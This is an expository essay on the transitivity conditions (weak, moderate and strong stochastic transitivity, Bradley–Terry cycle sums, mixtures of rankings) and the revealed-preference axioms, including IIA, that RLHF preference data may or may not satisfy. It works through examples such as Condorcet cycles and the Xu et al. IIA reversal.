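# Transitivity and Revealed-Preference Conditions for the Preference Data Used in RLHF

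## Pairwise comparisons and the score assumed behind them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly large language models, on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise but not write down as a formula, such as clarity or tact. A labeller, who may be a person or another AI model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt one number, and then trains the language model to write responses that receive high numbers.

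Comparisons can be turned into scores only if they are consistent with one another. If A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Preferences that follow the same rule are called transitive. Psychologists and economists have long tested whether people's choices are transitive. Economists have also added the revealed-preference axioms, further conditions under which a set of choices could come from someone with stable preferences. An RLHF dataset may fail any of these conditions.

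### Collecting comparisons

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. The developer trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects comparisons between responses and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimises the language model against the reward model. Comparisons are attractive because judging a response is easier than writing one. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey for statisticians (2026), which has the same title, takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The labeller preferred the second, longer answer. The chosen response only has to seem better than the other one shown, so both may be wrong.

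Interfaces differ in how much they record. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no neutral midpoint. A five-point scale allows a tie, as does Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models. Lambert explains that developers usually reduce the scale to a binary label, "chosen" or "rejected", before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

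Some pairwise comparisons are derived from ratings or rankings instead of being collected directly. In *UltraFeedback*, a widely used dataset, responses were rated separately, and the highest-rated one was then paired with a random lower-rated one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, with each ranking yielding 6 to 36 comparisons. Because a ranking puts responses in order, comparisons taken from a single ranking cannot form a cycle, even if the labeller's choices would have formed one had they judged each pair separately.

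The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. With that much disagreement, a single label is best read as one draw from a probability distribution. The preference probability p(A,B) is the probability that a specified labeller or population of labellers chooses A over B.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Nearly all reward models connect preference probabilities to scores through a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

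p(A,B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

The log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference in their scores, r(A) − r(B). If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives a 73% chance that the labeller chooses the higher-scoring response, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The model's probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. Gaps also add up, which makes the model restrictive. Suppose labellers choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Each gap is then 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, and the model predicts that labellers will choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 65% of the time, the model is wrong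 about these responses, even though the majority choices still rank A first, B second and C third.

To fit the scores, the developer picks those that make the observed comparisons most probable. In practice this means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function from the formula above. If A scores 1 above B, a comparison that A wins adds 0.31 to the total and a comparison that B wins adds 1.31. For a single pair compared 100 times, with A chosen 73 times, the best gap is log(73/27), or about 0.99. A real reward model has to serve all pairs and prompts at once. It is usually a language model whose output layer the developer has replaced with a small component that produces one number.

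*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single scalar score underlies them, probabilities depend only on the difference in scores, and there are no annotator-specific effects. It warns that real data often violate these assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, presents the formula as a convenient approximation, not a claim that human values are literally scalar.

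Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask when any scores could produce the preference probabilities that a dataset encodes. One sufficient condition is that, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come independently from two separate sources. A developer who pairs the output of a "good" generator with that of a "bad" one can therefore obtain data that satisfy Bradley–Terry by design. If such data pass a test of the model, the result is evidence of how the developer built the pairs, but little evidence of what anybody prefers.

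### From the score to the language model

The developer then trains the language model to raise the average score the reward model gives its responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probability distributions over responses differ. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the model in small steps.

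The exact solution of this problem multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often and A scores 1 higher. With β = 1, the trained model would write A about 2.7 times as often as B. With β = 0.1, it would write A about 22,000 times as often. The trained model can therefore almost always favor A even though B won 27% of the comparisons, which is why errors in the scores matter.

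Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the exact solution, which gives the trained model's probabilities in terms of the scores, to give the scores in terms of the probabilities. The score of a response equals β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that is the same for all responses to the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the developer can put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons. As Liu, Shi and Sun point out, DPO still assumes one scalar utility per response and the Bradley–Terry link between utilities and choices.

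### Majorities that no scores can reproduce

Preferences among as few as three responses can be impossible to represent with any scoring. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the Condorcet paradox, a classic example from voting theory. The labellers fall into three equal groups, and each labeller's own ranking is transitive.

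| Labellers | Ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| One third | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| One third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority choice | none | A (2/3) | B (2/3) | C (2/3) |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. Scores that matched these majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with another curve does not help, because the contradiction depends only on the order of the scores. Liu, Long and colleagues prove more generally that, if no pair is tied, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. A Bradley–Terry fit to the table gives all three responses the same score, and so predicts 50% for every pair.

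It is harder to say how often cycles should occur. The same researchers drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that if at least three labellers each draw a ranking from the Luce model, a standard random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. They conclude from this that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

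The theorem supports a weaker claim. In the Luce model, the whole population's preference probabilities have exactly the Bradley–Terry form, so scores describe them perfectly. The cycles occur in the votes of a small panel drawn from that population. For a fixed set of responses with unequal scores, they become rare as the panel grows.

### Four things that "the preferences" can mean

The thirds in the table are groups of labellers. They could equally be three states of mind of one labeller, or three kinds of prompt. The arithmetic would be the same, but the cycle would mean something different, so anyone who claims that "the preferences are transitive" has to specify which preferences they mean.

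One candidate is a single labeller's ranking of the responses to a prompt. Liu, Long and colleagues assume that every labeller has such a ranking, so every cycle in their results comes from combining different people's rankings. Real labellers may be less consistent. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert warns that preferences drift while people label and can be intransitive when the material is complex.

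People do not always give the same answer when they see the same pair again, so a labeller's choices are described by probabilities. *Transitivity of preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) quotes the psychologist Amos Tversky's observation that people "often choose x in some instances and y in others". Two common explanations are that the labeller has one fixed ranking and makes occasional errors, or that the labeller moves between several rankings and reports each one faithfully.

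The table can also describe a single labeller who spends a third of the time in each state of mind. This person holds a transitive ranking at every moment, but their overall choice probabilities are cyclic. They therefore violate weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if p(A,B) and p(B,C) are at least one half, so is p(A,C).

The distinction changes what researchers conclude from the same answers. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on an earlier experiment, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalysed the choices of 30 people who had each compared five lotteries, seeing each of the ten pairs 20 times. The original index had classed 18 people as intransitive. In the reanalysis, a transitive model fitted 14 people best, with a fixed ranking plus errors for eight and shifting rankings for six. Seven fell under models that permit intransitivity,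 and the evidence was too weak to classify the other nine. Researchers cannot run this analysis on a dataset in which each labeller saw each pair only once.

Most RLHF work concerns the pooled probabilities of many labellers on one prompt. The table shows that labellers with transitive preferences can produce intransitive pooled probabilities, and the reverse is just as easy to construct. If half the labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half hold the opposite cycle, every pooled probability is 50%. Three equal scores then fit the pooled probabilities exactly, although no labeller has transitive preferences.

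Pooled comparisons can also violate the Bradley–Terry model even when each labeller's choices fit it. Suppose a careful labeller scores A 2 points above B and B 2 points above C, while a careless one picks at random. Both fit the model. Pooled in equal numbers, their comparisons favour A over B 69% of the time, B over C 69%, and A over C 74%. Given the first two rates, Bradley–Terry would require 83% for A over C.

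Pooling also implicitly determines how much each labeller's view counts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that a score fitted to many evaluators is not a neutral "human preference", because it depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons and on the loss function. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) identifies the implicit voting rule as the Borda count, which ranks each option by its average win rate against the others.

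Finally, leaderboards pool votes over prompts. They compare whole language models, and the probability that one model beats another is an average over whatever prompts users bring. Let A, B and C in the table be three language models, and let the thirds be coding, mathematics and letter-writing prompts. The overall win rates then form a cycle even if all labellers agree on every prompt. A reward model can still fit these preferences because it scores responses prompt by prompt, so it can put A's answer first on a coding prompt and last on a mathematics prompt. But no single ranking of the three models agrees with all the win rates. Whether a leaderboard contains a cycle is therefore poor evidence of whether reward-model training data does.

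### The order of work

Checking a dataset should begin with choosing a condition and what it should apply to. Some uses require only that majority preferences contain no cycles, while others require the full Bradley–Terry rule.

Some preference datasets cannot test that condition. A dataset with two responses per prompt cannot reveal a cycle within a prompt, because a cycle needs at least three responses. Pairs taken from a single ranking cannot reveal one either. When the data do allow a test, the test must distinguish real violations from those that arise by chance in small samples.

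If a violation survives the test, the developer still has to find its cause, because careless labelling, disagreement between groups, a mixture of prompts and a real cycle in one person's judgments can all produce the same pattern in pooled votes. Depending on the cause, the developer may discard comparisons, collect more of them, model the groups separately, give up the single score, or accept the error.

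## Choosing which transitivity condition to check

When preferences are probabilities, "transitive" can mean several things. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry implies transitivity, but a dataset can pass a transitivity check and still fit Bradley–Terry poorly. Several conditions fall between transitivity and Bradley–Terry in strength, and they support different uses of the scores.

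Suppose labellers compare three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt. They choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, so p(A,B) = 0.60 and p(B,C) = 0.80. How often they choose A over C determines which transitivity conditions hold.

### From weak transitivity to Bradley–Terry

Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity all apply when p(A,B) and p(B,C) are at least one half, and each sets a minimum for p(A,C). Linear stochastic transitivity instead requires scores and a single curve, F, that turns every score gap into a probability. *A New and Flexible Approach to the Analysis of Paired Comparison Data* (Oliveira, Ailon and Davidov, 2018) calls F the comparison function. It rises with the score gap z and is symmetric, meaning that F(−z) = 1 − F(z). Bradley–Terry is the special case in which F is the logistic function.

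| Condition | Requirement | p(A,C) in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (WST) | p(A,C) is at least one half | 0.50 or more |
| Moderate | p(A,C) is at least the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C) | 0.60 or more |
| Strong | p(A,C) is at least the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C) | 0.80 or more |
| Linear | p(A,B) = F(r(A) − r(B)) for every pair, with some curve F | above 0.80 |
| Bradley–Terry | the same, with F logistic | 0.857 |

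If p(A,C) is 0.857, all five conditions hold. A value of 0.82 satisfies strong transitivity but not Bradley–Terry. At 0.65 only the moderate and weak conditions hold, and at 0.55 only the weak one. A value of 0.45 violates weak transitivity, because majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Each condition in the table implies the ones above it. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) sets out this hierarchy and places Thurstone's model, which uses the normal cumulative distribution function for F, alongside Bradley–Terry. The two models are hard to tell apart in practice. In the example, Thurstone's model predicts 0.863 for p(A,C).

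The conditions differ greatly in how much they exclude. Suppose the three pairwise choice probabilities for a triple are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. WST would hold in 75% of draws, moderate transitivity in 50% and strong transitivity in 25%. Bradley–Terry would hold in practically none, because any two of the probabilities determine the third exactly. Passing WST on a single triple is therefore weak evidence of consistent preferences.

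### What WST guarantees

Liu, Long and colleagues' result on Condorcet cycles assumed that no pair was tied. When ties are allowed, the condition is weak stochastic transitivity (WST), which holds exactly when responses can be scored so that the majority-preferred response in every pair scores higher and tied responses score equally. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) uses this equivalence to test whether language models' choices are coherent.

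One direction is immediate, because r(A) ≥ r(B) and r(B) ≥ r(C) imply r(A) ≥ r(C). If labellers have compared every pair, we can prove the other direction by giving each response one point for every response it beats or ties with, including itself. If A beats or ties with B, then by WST A also beats or ties with everything B does, so A has at least as many points as B. If A loses to B, then B gets every point A gets, plus a point for itself that A does not get, so B has more points. The points are therefore the required scores. With p(A,C) = 0.55, A gets 3 points, B gets 2 and C gets 1.

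The proof depends on two details that matter when checking data. The first is ties. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives a case in which option A ties with both B and C, but people choose B over C 70% of the time. There is no majority cycle, but WST fails because the two ties would require all three options to have equal scores. With only a few votes per pair, equal counts are common and are weak evidence that the underlying probabilities are equal.

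Checking triples can also miss cycles when some pairs were never compared. Suppose labellers compared A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, but never A with C or B with D. No three of these responses have all their pairs compared, so a check of triples finds nothing, yet the four majorities may still form a cycle. When pairs are missing like this, the developer has to look for longer cycles too.

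WST also ignores the size of a majority. *Transitivity of preferences* objects that it treats a choice probability of 0.500001 the same as a certainty. Song and colleagues try to correct this for AI models by replacing one half with 0.75 or 0.9 throughout the definition. They describe these versions as stricter than WST, but neither version implies WST. In the example, p(A,B) is only 0.60, so the 0.75 version places no requirement on p(A,C), and even 0.45 passes. Moderate transitivity does take the size of a majority into account. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 0.75, it requires p(A,C) to be at least 0.75, and the same holds for any other threshold above one half.

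### Pairs that are hard to compare

The weak, moderate and strong conditions differ in how much they allow for pairs that are hard to compare. In Si's example, a professor buying a laptop chooses easily between two that differ only in colour, but her choices are much less predictable when the laptops differ in brand, operating system, speed and storage. A choice probability near one half may therefore mean that two options are about equally good, or that one is better but the buyer finds it hard to tell which.

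To represent this, give each pair a difficulty c(A,B) in addition to the scores:

p(A,B) = F([r(A) − r(B)] / c(A,B)).

If the difficulties can be any positive numbers, the formula is equivalent to WST. If they must also behave like distances, so that c(A,C) is never more than c(A,B) + c(B,C), the formula is equivalent to moderate transitivity. He and Natenzon proved this equivalence, and *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) lists several standard choice models that fit the formula. Under strong transitivity, the probability depends only on the two scores.

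Under strong transitivity, if labellers prefer A to B, then A does at least as well as B against every third response, so comparing B with C also gives information about A and C. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* that this helps when data are sparse. With one comparison for each pair among n items, the average squared error of the best possible estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, nearly as fast as under Bradley–Terry. Under weak or moderate transitivity alone, the worst-case error is almost as large as with no assumption. However, the method that achieves the fast rate has to search all possible orderings, which makes it too slow for large sets.

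With three responses, linear transitivity adds almost nothing to strong transitivity, because a suitable curve F will fit any three probabilities that satisfy the strong condition. Shah and colleagues show with four cars how the two come apart. Buyers choose car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, and car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8. They always choose car 2 over car 4. If these probabilities came from score gaps, the first two would imply

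r(1) − r(2) > r(3) − r(4).

Adding r(2) − r(3) to both sides gives r(1) − r(3) > r(2) − r(4). Buyers should then choose car 1 over car 3 more often than they choose car 2 over car 4, but they choose it less often. The figures are consistent with buyers always choosing a car that is at least 10 kilometres per litre more fuel-efficient, and otherwise choosing by comfort. Labellers who always reject a response with a serious factual error and otherwise judge by style could produce the same pattern.

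Shah and colleagues think the distinction matters in practice. They cite an experimental study in which Ballinger and a co-author rejected every comparison function they tried but found that strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny".

### The cycle sum

Bradley–Terry fixes p(A,C) exactly because log-odds add up. Write L(A,B) for log[p(A,B) / p(B,A)], the log-odds of choosing A over B. Under Bradley–Terry this equals r(A) − r(B). Going from A to B to C and back to A gives

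L(A,B) + L(B,C) + L(C,A) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

In a loop of any length, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the scores cancel. The total on the left is the cycle sum.

Conversely, if every cycle sum is zero, Bradley–Terry scores exist. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the equivalence for any connected comparison graph in which no probability is 0 or 1. To construct the scores, we assign 0 to one reference response. Every other response's score is the sum of the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to the reference. All chains give the same total, because going out along one and back along another makes a loop, and every loop sums to zero. If labellers compared A with B, one chain from A goes to B first and then follows B's own chain, so r(A) = L(A,B) + r(B), which is the Bradley–Terry rule.

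The scores are unique apart from a constant added to all of them. If the comparison graph has separate pieces, each piece has its own constant, so score gaps between pieces are arbitrary. If labellers compared every pair, checking triangles is enough, because any longer loop can be divided into triangles.

In the example, L(A,B) is log(0.60/0.40) = 0.405 and L(B,C) is log(0.80/0.20) = 1.386. Their sum is 1.792, or odds of 6 to 1, so L(A,C) equals the sum only if p(A,C) is 6/7, or 0.857.

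| p(A,C) | Cycle sum | Strongest of the weak, moderate, strong and Bradley–Terry conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| 0.857 | 0 | Bradley–Terry |
| 0.82 | 0.28 | Strong |
| 0.65 | 1.17 | Moderate |
| 0.55 | 1.59 | Weak |
| 0.45 | 1.99 | None |

The rule can also be written without logarithms:

p(A,B) × p(B,C) × p(C,A) = p(B,A) × p(C,B) × p(A,C).

*Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) calls this the product rule. The left side is the probability that three independent comparisons form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, and the right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. Bradley–Terry therefore allows cycles among individual labels, as long as both directions are equally likely. With p(A,C) = 6/7, each direction has a probability of 6.9%, so about 14% of such triples would be cyclic even though the model holds exactly.

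Pukdee and colleagues give an equivalent rule. Bradley–Terry holds exactly when you can assign each response a positive number so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. Here the numbers could be 6 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C.

The log-odds are infinite when labellers always make the same choice. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* covers this case by sorting the options into tiers. People always choose an option from a higher tier over one from a lower tier, and within a tier the odds follow Bradley–Terry.

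### Choices from a mixture of rankings

The conditions so far restrict the preference probabilities directly. The mixture model instead derives them from the assumption that each choice comes from a transitive ranking drawn at random, as with the three equal groups, or three states of mind, that produced the Condorcet cycle.

A mixture cannot produce every set of probabilities. A share p(A,B) of the rankings put A above B, and a share p(B,C) put B above C. These shares must overlap by at least p(A,B) + p(B,C) − 1, and every ranking in the overlap puts A above C. Therefore

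p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality, and it must hold for every assignment of the labels A, B and C to the three responses. For up to five responses, probabilities that satisfy all the triangle inequalities always fit some mixture. For six or more, as *Transitivity of preferences* explains, the inequalities are necessary but not sufficient.

Probabilities can be consistent with a mixture of rankings and still violate WST. With p(A,C) = 0.45 in the example, the left side of the inequality is 0.95, so a mixture is possible. For example, 45% of labellers could rank the responses A, B, C, 35% B, C, A, 15% C, A, B, and 5% C, B, A.

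Pairwise choice probabilities can also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity (WST) but fit no mixture of rankings. Suppose p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.95 and p(A,C) is 0.55. WST holds because all the majorities agree with the order A, B, C. But if 95% of rankings put A above B and 95% put B above C, at least 90% must put A above C. The probabilities therefore violate the triangle inequality, p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1, because the left side is 1.35.

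Moderate transitivity rules out this second kind of case. If p(A,C) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, the left side is at most the larger one, which cannot exceed 1. So for up to five responses, any probabilities that satisfy moderate transitivity also fit a mixture. Si shows that strong transitivity guarantees a mixture for up to six options, but not for seven.

The mixture model can be used to check whether disagreement alone could explain a violation in pooled votes. Si applies it to Clithero's experiment on snack foods, in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. Strong transitivity would require at least 84% for the last pair. The violation could arise because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but the figures also fit a population in which each person has a fixed ranking: 58%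 prefer KitKat, then M&M's, then fruit snacks, 39% put fruit snacks first, and 3% put them between the two chocolates. In this experiment and another on judgments of image similarity, Si finds that differences between people explain the departures from strong transitivity better than difficulty of comparison does.

If pooled votes fail the triangle inequality by more than chance allows, disagreement between consistent labellers cannot be the whole explanation. Adding ordinary noise to each labeller's choices does not explain the failure either. Si proves that, for up to six options, a population whose members each choose probabilistically but satisfy strong transitivity can produce only probabilities that a mixture of fixed rankings could also produce. The developer then has reason to suspect that some pairs are harder to judge than others, or that labellers used different criteria for different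 pairs.

### Matching the condition to the use

Some developers sample several responses to a prompt and keep only the best. This requires one response that majorities prefer to each of the others. WST guarantees that such a response exists, or that several tie for first place, but it is stronger than necessary. A cycle among the third, fourth and fifth responses doesn't matter if majorities prefer the first response to each of the others.

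A Bradley–Terry reward model may not rank the best response first, even when one exists. With p(A,C) = 0.55, majorities prefer A to B and to C. But A wins only 57.5% of its comparisons on average, while B wins 60% because of its large majority over C. If labellers compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.77 for B, 0.70 for A and 0 for C. Bradley–Terry ranks B first because, with balanced comparisons, it orders responses by their average win rate.

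A developer who wants the fitted scores to rank responses correctly therefore needs more than WST, and even moderate transitivity is not enough. In one of Xing's examples, p(A,B) and p(A,C) are both about 60% and p(B,C) is about 88%. Moderate transitivity holds, but the fit again ranks B above A. Strong transitivity is sufficient when the comparisons are balanced, because A does at least as well as B against every third response, so its average win rate cannot be lower.

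RLHF usually also relies on the size of score gaps, which determines how strongly training favours one response over another. WST does not justify this, because scores of 3, 2 and 1 reproduce the same majorities as scores of 100, 2 and 1. Linear transitivity makes the gaps meaningful only once the developer knows the curve F. For the standard Bradley–Terry loss, the relevant check is whether the cycle sums are zero, and a developer should look at the size of any violations as well as their number.

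Even when cycle sums are zero, a gap measures how reliably labellers choose one response over the other, which may differ from how much better it is. Suppose labellers choose the corrected version of a response 95% of the time, whether the correction fixes a typo or a drug dose. Bradley–Terry assigns both corrections a gap of 2.9. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes this objection, and reports that Bradley–Terry poorly predicted labellers' direct ratings of how strong their preferences were. It adds that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, which cannot show how often labellers would choose each response. A reward model can combine evidence from similar pairs, but its gaps then depend on both Bradley–Terry and how well the model generalises.

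A consistent bias can also pass the check. Xing considers labellers who favour familiar formats or concise answers regardless of quality. If the bias adds a fixed amount to each response's score, it cancels around every loop just as quality does, so the cycle sums are all zero even though the scores measure quality and format together.

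## What revealed-preference axioms require of preference data

The revealed-preference axioms are conditions that a record of choices must meet if one person with stable preferences made all of them. They restrict the choices themselves, whereas stochastic transitivity and Bradley–Terry restrict the probabilities of choices.

Economists developed the axioms for shoppers, whose preferences they had to infer from purchases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* traces the history. Paul Samuelson stated the weak axiom in 1938, and Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains of choices in 1950. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved which finite sets of purchases a utility function can explain, and in 1982 Hal Varian set out the testing procedures that economists still use. RLHF labellers make no purchases and usually see only two responses at a time, so some of these axioms place little or no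 constraint on their choices.

### The weak and strong axioms on pairs

The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) applies to choices from menus, the sets of responses a labeller chooses from. If a labeller chooses A from a menu that contains B, they must never choose B from a menu that contains A.

If a labeller chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, the choices form a cycle but still satisfy WARP, because the axiom can fail only when two responses appear together more than once, and here each pair appears once. If the same labeller then chooses from all three, any choice violates WARP. Choosing A conflicts with the earlier choice of C over A, choosing B with A over B, and choosing C with B over C.

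When every choice is between two options, WARP requires only that the same pair always gets the same decision, so data with one label per pair cannot violate it. If two labellers disagree about a pair, their pooled labels violate WARP, even though neither labeller was inconsistent. At the InstructGPT labellers' rate of agreement, this would happen more than a quarter of the time when two of them judged the same pair. A labeller who reverses their own earlier judgment also violates WARP. Replacing each pair's labels with the majority preference doesn't make the test more useful, because each pair then has only one label and WARP holds automatically.

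Houthakker's strong axiom also covers indirect comparisons. If a chain of choices leads from A to B, as when a labeller chooses A over C and C over B, the labeller must never choose B when A is available. The three pairwise choices in the three-response cycle violate this axiom, even if the labeller never chooses from all three responses at once. For pairwise choices without ties, the strong axiom is equivalent to having no cycles of any length, so it also rules out a cycle of four responses that a check of triples would miss.

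Economists state the strong axiom for purchases at given prices. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) summarises Richter's 1966 version for arbitrary menus, called the congruence axiom. The chooser may pick several options from a menu as equally good. The axiom forbids any loop in which each option was chosen from a menu that also contained the next, and the chooser rejected the next option in at least one step. Richter proved that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some preference order puts the chosen options, and only those, at the top of every menu.

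We can apply the congruence axiom to majority preferences by treating an exact tie as a choice of both responses. If labellers compared every pair, the axiom is then equivalent to weak stochastic transitivity (WST).

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

WARP is too strict for pooled labels because any disagreement violates it. Its probabilistic counterpart, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), requires that the odds of choosing A over B not depend on which other options are available.

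Bradley–Terry covers only pairs. The multinomial logit model, its usual extension to larger menus, sets the probability of choosing response A to exp(r(A)) divided by the sum of exp(r(X)) over every response X on the menu, where r is the reward. The odds of A over B are then exp(r(A) − r(B)) on any menu that contains both, so independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds.

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences about text cannot satisfy IIA, because almost any response has near-equivalents. In their example, the possible guesses at a person's favourite pet are "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population prefers dogs, and the other half prefers cats and is indifferent between "cat" and "feline".

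| Menu | Multinomial logit | What this population chooses |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| dog, cat, feline | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

Adding "feline" splits the cat lovers but gives dog lovers no reason to change their choice, so the odds of "dog" over "cat" rise from 1:1 to 2:1.

Everyone in this example has stable preferences, and the pairwise probabilities satisfy Bradley–Terry exactly with three equal scores, because every pair splits evenly. A dataset of pairs can therefore pass every test of Bradley–Terry and still come from people who violate IIA on larger menus. But if IIA holds for a menu of three and its three pairs, the pairs must satisfy Bradley–Terry, because the odds for each pair are ratios of the same three numbers and all the cycle sums are therefore zero.

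### How a larger menu can favour the less popular response

Xu and colleagues show that violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can reverse the ranking a reward model learns. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response, 40% prefer another, and each person is indifferent between responses of the kind they prefer. If a menu contains two responses of the popular kind and one of the other, the 60% split their choices evenly, so each popular response gets 30% and the remaining response gets 40%. A multinomial logit fit then scores the response of the less popular kind higher by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. If the menu had contained one response of each kind, the popular one would have scored higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

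The researchers prove a general version of the result for menus of three or more responses sampled from the base language model. The scores favour the wrong kind if the share of people who prefer the popular kind is smaller than that kind's average share of responses in menus that contain both kinds. In pairs, the average share is always one half, so any majority is enough. If the base model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, the average share in menus of four is 66%, so the scores favour the wrong kind even when 60% of people prefer the popular one. The reversal is more likely when the base model writes the popular kind more often.

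Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, both DPO and reward-model training followed by optimisation then produce a language model that almost never writes the popular kind. The result is this extreme partly because, in their setup, the penalty for moving away from the reference model loses weight as the dataset grows. With a fixed penalty, the model would shift in the same direction, but not completely.

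They also tested the effect on a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", which GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. GPT-4 also simulated the labellers, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. The simulated labellers chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whatever the size of the menu.

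When each menu had one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each menu had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%. It tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher because the lone GPT-3.5 answer won about 30% of the choices, while each GPT-4 answer won about 23%. The experiment shows that the failure can occur in a neural reward model, but the researchers chose a lopsided menu and simulated the labellers, so it doesn't show how often ordinary datasets are affected.

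Xu and colleagues suggest that converting larger menus to pairs might help, but whether it does depends on what the labellers reported. Suppose 100 labellers see the menu with two popular responses. If they name only their favourite, and the developer records it as beating the other two, the less popular response beats each popular one by 40 to 30, so the error remains. If they rank all three, 60 labellers put both popular responses above the other one, and the pairs correctly favour each popular response by 60 to 40. The InstructGPT labellers gave full rankings, so their pairs avoid this problem.

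Comparing responses in pairs does not protect every training method, however. Inclusive learning is meant to make a model write each kind of response as often as people prefer it, and it uses the log-probability of a response as its score. If 60% of people prefer one kind of response to another, each response of the popular kind should be 1.5 times as probable as each response of the other kind. With 10 possible responses of the popular kind and 100 of the other, the model would write the popular kind only 13% of the time (15/115), rather than 60%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because an idea that takes more words can be phrased in more ways.

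### Training on choices from larger menus

Larger menus still appeal to developers because each judgment provides more information. In many academic studies, a reward model scores several responses to a prompt and the researchers keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) instead train on the whole menu. The labeller either names the best response or ranks the top few.

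One of the two choice models is the multinomial logit. In this model, a labeller ranks the top two responses by choosing the best from the full menu and then the best of those left. Suppose exp(r) is 6 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. The labeller picks A first with probability 6/11 and then B with probability 4/5, so the ranking "A, then B" has a probability of 44%.

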